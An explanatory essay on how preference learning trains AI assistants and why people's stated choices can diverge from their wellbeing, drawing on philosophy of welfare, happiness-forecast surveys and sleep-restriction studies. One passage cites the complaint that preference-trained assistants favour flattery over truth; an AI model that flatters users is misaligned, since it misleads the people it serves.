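# When what people say they want conflicts with their wellbeing: the limits of teaching AI values through preferences

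## How AI systems learn from preferences, and what wellbeing means

AI developers teach assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT what a good answer looks like largely by asking people which of two answers they prefer. This is a form of preference learning, which means training an AI system to pursue goals inferred from people's choices, ratings or behaviour. It assumes that giving people what they prefer makes their lives go better, an idea that economists and philosophers were disputing long before chatbots existed. Often it does, but what people ask for can conflict with their wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go for them, even in something as ordinary as rest.

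Someone with a report due on Friday asks an assistant at one in the morning to help them keep working. The assistant could follow the request and start on the next paragraph. It could go by their habit of working past midnight most nights this month, which may mean they like working late. It could go by their statement last week that they wanted to sleep more. Or it could go by what sleep researchers have found about people in general and suggest going to bed. The person's request conflicts with what they said last week, so the assistant cannot decide simply by doing what the user says.

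### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The standard technique for training AI systems on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its core: raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer, and training on this feedback makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

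In more detail, a language model first writes two answers to the same prompt. For the 1 a.m. request, answer A might draft the next paragraph with a word of encouragement, while answer B drafts it too but mentions the hour and last week's wish. A rater picks one. Developers collect a great many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single number, its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

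P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. So the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers start with the raters' choices and adjust the model until its predicted probabilities match them as closely as possible. If 73 raters out of 100 chose A, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is again about 1.

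Developers then train the assistant itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because this process repeats many times, a small bias in the ratings can grow into a strong tendency in the assistant's answers.

Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding ten to every score leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so a score is not an amount of benefit to anyone. A gap of 1 could come from a hundred raters who each lean mildly towards A, or from 73 who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B. The formula also has no term for why a rater chose, or for how the person with the report felt on Thursday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes "goodness-of-a-kind" preferences from all-things-considered ones. A rater who judges that A is the better piece of drafting help has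 expressed the first kind. That judgment doesn't settle whether anyone should be drafting at 1 a.m., which the rater was quite possibly never asked.

Learning from preferences works well for much of what assistants do. Anderson and colleagues point out that it suits tasks where people can judge success immediately, such as following instructions or writing code that runs. They worry about people who ask an assistant about their love life, a difficult choice or a plan for the coming years, because the answer these people welcome is often not the one that helps them most. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the same complaint more generally, giving the examples of flattery over truth and quick answers over real understanding.

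Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human feedback with synthetic training data generated from written specifications or "constitutions", though human feedback still plays a central role. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes post-training that aims at the values in Claude's constitution, and also crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection".

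The written principles in *Claude's Constitution*, whose primary author is Askell and to which Carlsmith was a major contributor, more or less cover the 1 a.m. problem. The document asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unspoken standards for an answer, autonomy and wellbeing. In one example, a user must fix some code or lose their job, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Claude is also asked to give "appropriate weight" to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic (going against people's wishes for their own good). This is sensible, but the person at 1 a.m. has an immediate desire to go on, a right to decide about their own night and probably an interest in sleep, and the hard part, deciding how much each should count, is left to judgment.

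### What the assistant could follow

"Preference" can mean at least three things. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a request, a rating or a survey answer. A revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from what they do, such as clicking, paying or staying up. An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes informed preferences from "ideal" ones, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. An informed preference requires less. For someone working on a report at 1 a.m., it may require only that they know how long the report will take and think for a minute about tomorrow.

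The most widely used classification of goals for AI alignment comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel. It separates six goals that people tend to conflate when they talk about "aligning" AI. Each appears below with the 1 a.m. request as the example and one difficulty that Gabriel raises for it.

| The AI follows | At 1 a.m. it might | A difficulty |
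|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the next paragraph, and the next | Excessive literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | Find the quickest way to a finished report | People can form irrational or misinformed intentions |
| Revealed preferences | Treat a month of late nights as what the person likes | People often choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Work out what the person would want if they had the facts | Full information is compatible with self-harming aims |
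| Interests or wellbeing | Recommend whatever is objectively best for the person | Other people have interests and claims too |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do | Someone has to choose whose values |

Gabriel explains why habits are hard to interpret, even though they look like the most scientific of these guides because an AI system can observe them. For any observed behaviour, there is a large set of goals that would make it the best choice, a problem AI researchers call degeneracy. Someone who works late every night for a month may love the work, dread their manager or be unable to put the laptop down, and would want different things from an assistant in each case. Addiction, ignorance and heavy discounting of the future can also lead people to make choices that harm them. People adjust their wants to poor options too, so somebody who has never had a free evening may have stopped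 wishing for one, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough, and its simplest example is that people click on links without benefiting from them.

Gabriel is fairly sympathetic to the idea of following people's interests. He thinks that disagreement about what wellbeing contains is relatively narrow, and that an AI built to serve people's interests would not help them harm themselves. He still finds the idea incomplete, because something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it, as with stealing. He prefers moral principles that combine some personal direction with objective limits. But few of these complications about other people arise when one person is deciding about a single night. The gap between what the person wants and what is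 good for them remains, and describing it requires some account of what "good for them" means.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort the accounts into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets them out with their standard troubles.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A late night spent finishing something is then bad for someone if and only if the misery of the following days outweighs the satisfaction of getting it done. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you wanted, such as that of writing a great novel, without your actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they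 care about more than how life feels.

Desire theory is the view that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. It avoids the experience machine objection, since a person who wants to write a novel does not get that wish by hallucinating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economics contributed a good deal to the theory's dominance. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices and express as numbers. Reward models in some ways continue this approach, since they learn from people's choices to give AI outputs numerical scores.

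Desire theorists have trouble saying which desires count. If only present ones do, then an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his head to spite his mother is better off for pulling the trigger, which is absurd. If all the desires in a life count, and more satisfaction is always better, then people are better off taking Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning that the addict can always satisfy for free. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or by counting only informed desires. These replies change the answer for the person with the report. If only present desires count, helping them work is good for them because they want it now, but if wider wishes get more weight, last week's remark about sleep may matter more than tonight's request.

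Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Health is a natural candidate for the list, and including it would mean including rest. Critics find these theories elitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Others add autonomy to the list, which makes running one's own life part of wellbeing.

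### Why follow preferences at all

People give three quite different reasons for doing what someone prefers, often in the same breath.

One view is that people know best what is good for them, so their preferences are evidence of it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows immeasurably more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) argues that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. It denies, however, that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences.

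The philosopher Gil Hersch, a critic of this account, lists three conditions it needs in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*: people must have true beliefs about their options, they must be competent judges of what is good for them, and their choices must aim at their own good. Someone who drinks a glass of water without knowing it contains arsenic does not meet the first condition. A smoker may judge correctly that she should quit, yet carry on through weakness of will. A mildly hungry person who gives his sandwich to a starving stranger has made no mistake, but he was not aiming at his own good. Similarly, the person working at 1 a.m. may wrongly think the deadline is fixed, misjudge what another short night will do to them, or be working late to spare a colleague.

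Checking whether the conditions hold requires an idea of wellbeing that is independent of preferences. According to Hersch, Hausman relies on platitudes, which are claims nearly everyone accepts, such as that illness makes people worse off. Hersch gives the example that a weekend of recreation is better for a person than a weekend of work, other things being equal. That can be true even if Casey would do better to work this particular weekend for an extra million dollars. Platitudes are too general to settle many specific choices, and there is surely none about whether to stop at one o'clock or at two. Hersch's main objection is that the reasoning that lets us treat choices as evidence of wellbeing also lets us use life-satisfaction surveys and measures such as life expectancy. When these disagree with people's choices, the evidential account gives no reason to favor the choices. On this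 reasoning, the request at 1 a.m., last week's wish and the sleep research all count as evidence.

Another reason for following preferences is that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. This view, desire theory, makes the link between preferences and wellbeing a matter of definition. Fumagalli contrasts it with Hausman and McPherson's view that satisfying preferences only provides evidence of welfare. If satisfying any preference constituted welfare, an assistant that did as it was told could never fail its user. But Fumagalli defends the theory only for informed preferences, so it supports following a guess about what the person would want with better information, which may not match what they typed. An older objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Aristotle, is that we want things because we think they are good, and that wanting them does not make them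 good. Someone who longs for eight hours' sleep presumably thinks the sleep would do them good, and it would be odd if the whole benefit came from satisfying the longing.

The remaining reason is that people have the authority to run their own lives, whether or not they run them well. Mill held that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling them, and called each of us "the proper guardian of his own health", though he allowed others to reason, persuade and even entreat. He wrote that a person's own way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode", and not because it is best in itself. How far Mill believed in authority as a separate reason is open to dispute, since he also disclaimed any appeal to abstract right and made utility the final test. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two strands in Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the value of free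 choice itself, and doubts that the utilitarian strand can support Mill's nearly absolute ban on paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the pure form of the argument from authority, which holds that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole.

Each of these reasons can fail without the others failing. The smoker's choice is poor evidence of what is good for her, but most people would say the decision is still hers. Hausman and McPherson reject desire theory but still trust people's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a highly élitist view of wellbeing is logically compatible with a strict ban on paternalism, so people can keep authority over their own choices even if both of the other reasons fail. Authority can also fail when a person's judgement is sound. A lorry driver may judge correctly that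 driving through the night would be best for him, since he needs the money and can sleep all weekend. His preference is then good evidence of his own good, but on Mill's principle he has no right to act on it if he endangers others on the road.

*Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman, 2012), which discusses public policy, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. That follows only if a person's right to decide counts for little, which a defender of Mill would deny. The disagreement affects how an assistant should respond to a request made at 1 a.m. If the request matters as evidence of the person's welfare, strong enough findings about sleep could outweigh it. If it matters because the person has the right to decide, the assistant may mention those findings, but they cannot override the request, however strong they are.

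People's right to run their own lives is also a rather poor justification for preference learning. The choices that shape a reward model come mostly from other people, who compared answers to other prompts and won't live with the consequences of what the user does. Their ratings may be decent evidence of what users tend to like, but they can't replace a user's own decision about their life.

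## Choosing a better-paid job that leaves less sleep

Following people's preferences would be easier to defend if everyone chose whatever they expected to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do. They described pairs of imaginary options and asked people which option in each pair they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

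In one pair, the respondent decides between two new jobs that are "exactly the same in almost every way" apart from hours and pay. The first pays $80,000 a year, has reasonable hours and allows "about 7.5 hours of sleep on the average work night". The second pays $140,000 but "requires you to go to work at unusual hours" and allows only around 6 hours of sleep. The respondent then answers two questions: "which do you think would give you a happier life as a whole?" and "which do you think you would choose?"

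The second job pays $60,000 a year more but leaves an hour and a half less sleep each work night. Over 240 work nights, that is 360 hours of lost sleep, or about $167 before tax for each hour. Unusual hours might also put people off for other reasons, such as seeing less of their children, so the choice isn't purely between sleep and money.

### How often choice and expected happiness agreed

The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 Cornell students. Each person saw only some of the 13 scenarios. Overall, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. To check their method, the researchers included a choice between a free slice of apple and a free slice of orange, where only 5% of people's choices conflicted with what they expected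 to make them happier.

For the two jobs, the answers of people who faced both questions were as follows.

| | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose sleep and expected to be happier with it | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Chose money and expected to be happier with it | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Chose money but expected to be happier with sleep | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Chose sleep but expected to be happier with money | 1% | 1% | 1% |

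(The students could also answer that the jobs would make them equally happy. The 8% who did so are not in the table, and rounding leaves the column at 99%.)

The share of people who chose the better-paid job varied widely between samples, but people who chose the job they expected to be less happy in nearly always chose the better-paid one. In each sample, roughly three in ten of those who picked the better-paid job expected to be happier in the other one. The same tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including a shorter commute and living near friends.

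Asking both questions may create some of the gap, since people might assume that two questions call for two different answers. So the researchers asked some respondents only one of the questions. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reports that in Denver 44% of one group chose the better-paid job, while 34% of another group thought it would make them more satisfied with life. Across the 13 comparisons of this type, the average gap was 7.4 percentage points, against 10.8 when the same people answered both questions. Asking both questions therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, but most of it remains when each person answers only one.

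### What people trade happiness for

The students also compared each pair of options on eleven other aspects of life, including health, family happiness, social status and sense of purpose. The researchers estimated how well each rating predicted the choice when the other ratings stayed fixed. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor. A one-point increase on its seven-point scale went with a shift of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The equivalent shift was 0.12 points for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for family happiness and control over one's life, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised that only to 41%.

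In the two-job scenario, purpose had a somewhat larger weight (0.17) and social status had none. Since the jobs are otherwise alike, students presumably saw purpose in what they could do with the extra money. Health didn't help to predict the choice either, which is odd because one job allows ninety minutes less sleep a night. Perhaps students who worried about their health had already taken it into account in their answer about happiness.

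Choosing an imaginary job has no consequences, so the same economists then studied a real decision that commits people to years of long hours. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of residencies, the training posts that follow medical school. The students rated their top four programmes for expected happiness and for nine features such as prestige, stress and social life. In the statistical model, prestige had a weight of 2.5 in the students' rankings and 0.0 in their expected happiness. The post's desirability for their partner had weights of 2.6 and 0.5. Social life had a smaller weight in the rankings (1.6) than in expected happiness (3.3).

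The researchers also combined the happiness students expected during the residency with the happiness they expected in the first ten years of practice, the rest of their career and retirement. The weights for this combined measure still didn't match those in the students' rankings, so giving up a few happy years for a happier career doesn't fully explain their choices.

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) widened the list to 136 aspects of wellbeing. The researchers asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that differed on a few randomly chosen aspects. In personal choices, the wellbeing of one's family ranked first, ahead of the family's happiness, one's own health and morality. Social status ranked near the bottom, which is hard to reconcile with the weight the medical students gave prestige in a real choice. They were different people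 making a different decision, but the researchers also suspect that respondents described the preferences they would like to have. If so, the survey answers reflect people's ideals better than their behaviour, and it isn't obvious which an outsider should go by.

### Whether taking the money is a mistake

A student may expect to be happier in the $80,000 job but say she would take the better-paid one that leaves less sleep. Whether that choice would make her life worse depends on what wellbeing is.

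A hedonist will say that the better-paid job makes her worse off if she is right that she will be less happy in it, however much the money helps other people. A desire theorist asks what she wants overall. If she knows what the job involves and still wants the money more, then taking the job is better for her, even though she will be less happy. An objective-list theorist judges the job by whether it gives her the things on a list of goods. Money is unlikely to be on the list, but health may be, and so may some of the things she could do with the money. On this view she might be worse off in the better-paid job even if she expected it to make her happier.

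The theories therefore disagree about how many people in the survey chose against their own wellbeing. Among the Cornell students, a hedonist who trusts the forecasts would count the 23% who took the better-paid job despite expecting to be happier with more sleep, and the 1% who chose more sleep despite expecting to be happier with the better-paid job. A desire theorist who assumes the students understood their options would count none of them. An objective-list theorist who ranks sleep above anything the salary could buy would count all 69% who took the better-paid job.

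Even the choice of survey question can favour one theory of wellbeing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, suggest that a question about happiness fits a hedonistic view, while one about life satisfaction fits desire theory. In Denver, 18% of patients chose the better-paid job even though they predicted that the other would give them a happier life as a whole. Only 5% chose it against their own prediction when the question was which job would make them more satisfied with life. When people think about satisfaction, they may already be including the things they would give up happiness for.

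### Wanting things for other people

Desire theory implies no conflict here only because it counts getting what you want as good for you, even when you want it for someone else's sake. Suppose the student takes the $140,000 job to pay for her brother's medical treatment. She expects to be tired and less happy, and she is, but her brother recovers, as she wanted. The theory implies that she is better off, whereas most people would say that she gave up some of her own good for his.

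The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, from his essay "Rational Fools" (1977), fits this case. You act from sympathy when you help others because knowing that they suffer makes you miserable, so you benefit too when their suffering ends. You act from commitment when knowing about their suffering doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it. People who act from commitment may choose an option that they believe is worse for them than another available one. Their choices are then no guide to their welfare, even when they know all the facts and reason perfectly well.

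Derek Parfit's examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) involve no sacrifice. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. He comes to want her to succeed, though they will never meet again. In a similar case, the stranger has an apparently fatal disease. Parfit wants her to recover, and she does, long after he has forgotten the meeting. Desire theory implies that her recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He found this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since he never hears the news and nothing in his life changes.

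Wants that concern other people are common. Many of the Cornell students explained their choices against their own happiness by mentioning the happiness of family and friends, and the two highest-ranked of the 136 aspects were both about the respondent's family.

Defenders of desire theory usually respond by limiting which desires count. Parfit's Success Theory, for example, counts only desires about one's own life. This excludes the desire about the stranger, but the brother's case is harder. The student's desire is about his life if she wants him to get well, but about her own if she wants to be the sister who got him treated. She probably wants both and has never had reason to separate them.

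In "Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?" (2019), Chris Heathwood argues that getting what we want benefits us only when it genuinely attracts us, not when we are merely disposed to pursue it. On this view, a student who takes the job out of duty, without enthusiasm, gains nothing just by getting it, but one who longs for her brother to recover does gain when he recovers. This seems closer to the truth than the Success Theory, at least for families. It doesn't by itself resolve the case of the stranger, whose recovery may have strongly attracted Parfit at the time.

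In an earlier paper, "Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism" (2006), Heathwood added the condition that the person must believe the desire has come true, so a recovery that Parfit never hears about doesn't benefit him. But Heathwood also argues there that the best version of desire theory is the best version of hedonism, because pleasure consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. A desire theorist who accepts this can no longer claim that the student is better off with the money just because she chose it.

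Knowingly choosing the less happy option can therefore reduce a person's wellbeing, but it doesn't have to. Some of the 23% probably lost nothing that mattered to them, while others would have been making a sacrifice. If people have authority over their own lives, both groups were entitled to choose as they did.

### Wrong forecasts, weak wills and other aims

All this assumes that the student can predict which job would make her happier, and she may not be able to. *Ecological Engineering* describes people as poor "affective forecasters", meaning that they are bad at predicting how events will affect their happiness. They underestimate how quickly they get used to things, so they expect a higher income to make them happier than it does. This could well be true of the 46% of students who chose the money and thought it would make them happier, but it doesn't explain the 23% who chose it thinking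 it would make them less happy. Their forecasts could also be wrong, in which case some of them would be happier than they expected.

Weakness of will might explain these choices. It is easier to see in another of Benjamin and colleagues' scenarios, in which a student is having "a really good time" in a friend's room late at night. The student can stay another hour, and probably feel tired all the next day, or go to bed. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, 17% would stay up although they expected to be happier going to bed, and 6% would go to bed although they expected to be happier staying up. Taking a job is less like this, because people normally decide once and have time to think.

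To look for weakness of will, the researchers also asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. The answer differed from the choice they predicted in 28% of cases, so a good many stated choices are not ones people fully endorse. When the researchers left those cases out, sense of purpose and control over one's life still helped to predict what people said they would choose, beyond expected happiness.

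The remaining explanation is that people deliberately pursue aims other than their own happiness, and this is what most of the students said. At the end of the survey, the researchers asked whether any choice they had made against their own happiness was a mistake they would want to change. Only 7% said yes, 73% said no, and 19% said they had never made such a choice. However, 23% thought they would regret their choice. Besides citing family and friends, many students mentioned putting long-term career success ahead of short-lived happiness.

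These answers covered all ten student scenarios together, so they don't show what the students thought about the jobs in particular. People can also be wrong about whether they have made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues discuss the psychologist Christopher Hsee's rival explanation that people making a choice give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. Somebody who did that would sincerely deny having made a mistake. The medical students are the best evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. They had months to deliberate and plenty of advice, and it would be strange to attribute their concern for a partner's wishes to giving too much weight to things they can count.

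### Learning from only one of the answers

A reward model trained on the Cornell students' choices between the two jobs would rank them in the opposite order from one trained on the same students' happiness forecasts. The students chose the better-paid job by 69% to 30%, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it would score about 0.8 higher in the first model. Their forecasts favoured the job that allowed more sleep by 52% to 47%, so that job would score about 0.1 higher in the second.

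The model trained on choices would predict fairly well which job students take. But developers who read its scores as a measure of expected happiness would misjudge a third of the students who chose the better-paid job. They also couldn't tell from the choices alone whether a student had overrated the salary, given in to temptation or had a brother to look after.

The model trained on forecasts would avoid the mistake of treating every choice as an attempt to be happy, but it would inherit any errors in the forecasts. It would also depend on what the students took "happier" to mean. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, found that people's accounts of how they answer such questions differ from what researchers assume, and that small changes in wording can reduce the difference. The model would also leave out whatever people value apart from their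 own happiness. An assistant that relied on it would tend to recommend the $80,000 job even to the student with the sick brother, because its training data doesn't record what she wants the money for.

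## Sleep loss people do not notice, and a sleep trial that experts misjudged

After two weeks, a student who takes the $140,000 job can judge from experience how she feels on six hours' sleep. If she said she felt fine, most people would believe her. In 2003, the sleep researcher Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *Sleep* that gives some reason to doubt such a report.

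### Two weeks of short nights

The researchers brought healthy adults aged 21 to 38 into a laboratory and randomly assigned them to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights, with no naps. A comparison group went without sleep for three nights. Forty-eight people took part in all, and everyone had three ordinary days beforehand and three recovery days afterwards.

The main test of attention is deliberately dull. For ten minutes, a person watches for a signal that appears at irregular intervals and presses a button each time they see it. A response that takes longer than half a second counts as a lapse. Participants also took tests of working memory and mental arithmetic, and rated how sleepy they felt.

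Among people who spent four or six hours in bed each night, lapses on the test kept increasing over the two weeks, and they increased faster in the four-hour group. Sleepiness ratings jumped after the first short nights but then rose only slightly, and they didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

The paper's summary says that six hours or less of sleep per night produced deficits equivalent to up to two nights without sleep, which makes six hours sound worse than it was. As soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out, the six-hour group reached the level of one lost night on lapses and working memory. Only the four-hour group reached the two-night level, and only on those two tasks, but even a deficit equivalent to one lost night is a lot to overlook.

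The researchers also fitted a simple formula to the results. Lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day during the experiment. That threshold leaves 8.16 hours for sleep. Someone with six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, 2.16 more than the threshold. Over 14 days the excess comes to about 30 hours, or about 58 for someone with four hours in bed. Anyone who uses this formula to tell people how long to sleep has adopted an optimisation theory of rest, which defines the right amount or timing of rest as whatever maximises some measured result, in this case alertness.

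### What feeling rested can tell a person

The participants' sleepiness was a poor measure of how well they were functioning, which is a problem for the view that we should follow people's preferences because they know best what is good for them. Mill thought that nobody could match a person's knowledge of their own feelings, and the experiment doesn't contradict him, since the participants may have described their sleepiness accurately. But someone who used how sleepy they felt to decide whether to continue with six-hour nights would be relying on a feeling that had nearly stopped changing while their attention was still getting worse.

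*Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness*, a study of women, reviews several other experiments. Most show the same early jump in sleepiness and modest later rise, but in one, by Lo and colleagues, people with six hours in bed felt no sleepier after the first night and then much sleepier as the nights went on. In an earlier week-long experiment, sleepiness ratings followed much the same course as lapses. So people do sometimes notice the effects of sleep loss, and the safest reading of Van Dongen's result is that they can't rely on noticing them.

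*Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared five hours of sleep a night with six and a half. Lapses increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, that rate more than doubled for people on five hours and hardly changed for those on six and a half. Someone who tried five-hour nights for a week and judged the results fairly would therefore underestimate the effects of a second week.

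People also differ widely in how sleep loss affects them. In *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction*, 43 young adults took the same ten-minute attention test after a period of short sleep. They averaged about four lapses, but the worst performer had 21, while 16 people had none. The people with no lapses tended to have earlier body clocks. These differences seem to last. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that vulnerability to sleep loss is like a trait, so someone who copes badly once will probably cope badly again. A user who tells an assistant that they manage perfectly well on six hours may be right. Neither their own impression nor a finding about the average person is strong evidence about whether they are.

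The 2003 experiment measured attention and memory, which are only part of a person's wellbeing. A half-second delay could kill a lorry driver, but someone drafting a report would probably not notice it. The participants also gained little from their extra waking hours, which they spent under observation in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, people stay up to earn money, see friends or have an hour to themselves after the children are asleep. The experiment therefore measured harm from short nights but left out nearly all the benefits that might justify it.

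### Half an hour more sleep in Chennai

If short nights do this much damage, giving tired people more sleep should help them. The economists Pedro Bessone, Gautam Rao, Frank Schilbach, Heather Schofield and Mattie Toma tested this in Chennai, India, in "The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021).

They hired 452 low-income adults for about a month of data-entry work, which let them record output precisely, and measured the workers' sleep with wrist-worn motion sensors. The workers spent about eight hours a night in bed but slept for only about five and a half, or around 69% of that time. Doctors would expect that proportion in people with insomnia or sleep apnoea.

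For three weeks, some workers received advice about sleep, regular encouragement, and things to make sleeping at home easier, such as mattresses, earplugs and fans. Others received much the same help and were also paid for sleeping longer. Separately, the researchers offered some workers a half-hour nap each afternoon in a quiet room at the office.

With help sleeping at night, people slept 27 minutes longer, but they did it by staying in bed longer, and their sleep was no less interrupted. Experts in sleep science and economics, whom the researchers had asked for predictions, expected clear benefits, including higher output. The researchers detected no benefits to cognition, productivity, decision-making or wellbeing. People worked slightly fewer hours, presumably because they spent more time in bed.

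The naps did better, raising an overall index of outcomes by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Productivity, cognition and psychological wellbeing all improved. But naps also took up working time. Workers who napped earned more than those who took a half-hour break, but less than those who worked through that time. A worker who needs the money could reasonably turn down a nap that would make him feel better, even if he knew everything the economists found.

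Schilbach has suggested that poor sleep quality explains why extra sleep at night helped so little. If so, another half hour of hot, noisy, interrupted sleep does little good, while a short nap in a quiet room does some. The explanation fits the results, but the trial can't confirm it because no group got better-quality sleep at night. The naps also differed from sleep at night in other ways, such as coming in the middle of the working day.

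An extra 27 minutes of sleep a night may be too little to make a difference. Van Dongen's participants lost far more than that every night. By his formula, a worker who sleeps five and a half hours is awake 2.66 hours too long each day, and 27 more minutes of sleep would reduce that to 2.21. The excess would still accumulate, but about a sixth more slowly. The formula can't hold for people who have slept this little for years, because it predicts that their lapses would increase without end. At some point the damage must level off or people must adapt, but two weeks in a laboratory is too short to show when.

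The laboratory findings may all be true even though the forecast based on them was wrong. If an assistant that knew the research had persuaded these workers to go to bed earlier, they would have lost some working time and gained no measurable benefit over three weeks. That doesn't show that the workers judged their own sleep well. They already spent eight hours a night in bed, but they may have lacked a quieter place to sleep.

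### Students who wanted more sleep than they got

People often have firm views about how much they want to sleep, which is different from how rested they feel. In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2022) gave fitness trackers to 508 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh. The students slept an average of 6.85 hours on weeknights. Yet 94% said their ideal was more than seven hours, and 67% said it was at least eight.

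People tend to answer generously when asked for an ideal, and the researchers acknowledge that some students may have ignored the demands of term when they gave theirs. The students' regrets are therefore better evidence. In the last round of the study, among students who had gone to bed later than their ideal at least once in two weeks, 82% had some regrets about it and 55% had regrets most of the time.

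For three weeks, the researchers also paid some students to meet their own sleep targets from Monday to Thursday. The students could choose a bedtime between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and a length of sleep between seven and nine hours. Anyone who only wanted the money should have chosen the easiest targets, 1 a.m. and seven hours. About 60% chose stricter targets at least once. They missed those targets more than half the time and lost around $10 a week by setting them.

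When the researchers asked students in the last round why they had done this, 92% of those who answered said to motivate themselves and 2% said to please the researchers. Only 60% said they had known it might cost them money, so not every strict target should be read as a deliberate sacrifice. Students were much less keen on an explicit fine, and only 7% took a contract that added penalties for missed nights with no extra reward.

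Of the students who set their targets before 3 p.m., 51% chose a bedtime earlier than 1 a.m., compared with 42% of those who set them later. Organised people answering email early can't be the only explanation, because the researchers sent the survey at random times and students who received it before noon chose earlier bedtimes more often. Economists would attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. An assistant that asked the same person about the same night at breakfast and again at 1 a.m. might well get two sincere but conflicting answers.

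The payments raised the share of nights with seven to nine hours' sleep by about six percentage points, but raised average sleep by only five to seven minutes. Students went to bed about 25 minutes earlier and cut their screen time by around 40 minutes, with no significant change in studying. Some of the improvement lasted after the payments stopped. Setting targets without payment, which is about as much as an assistant could offer, had no significant effect.

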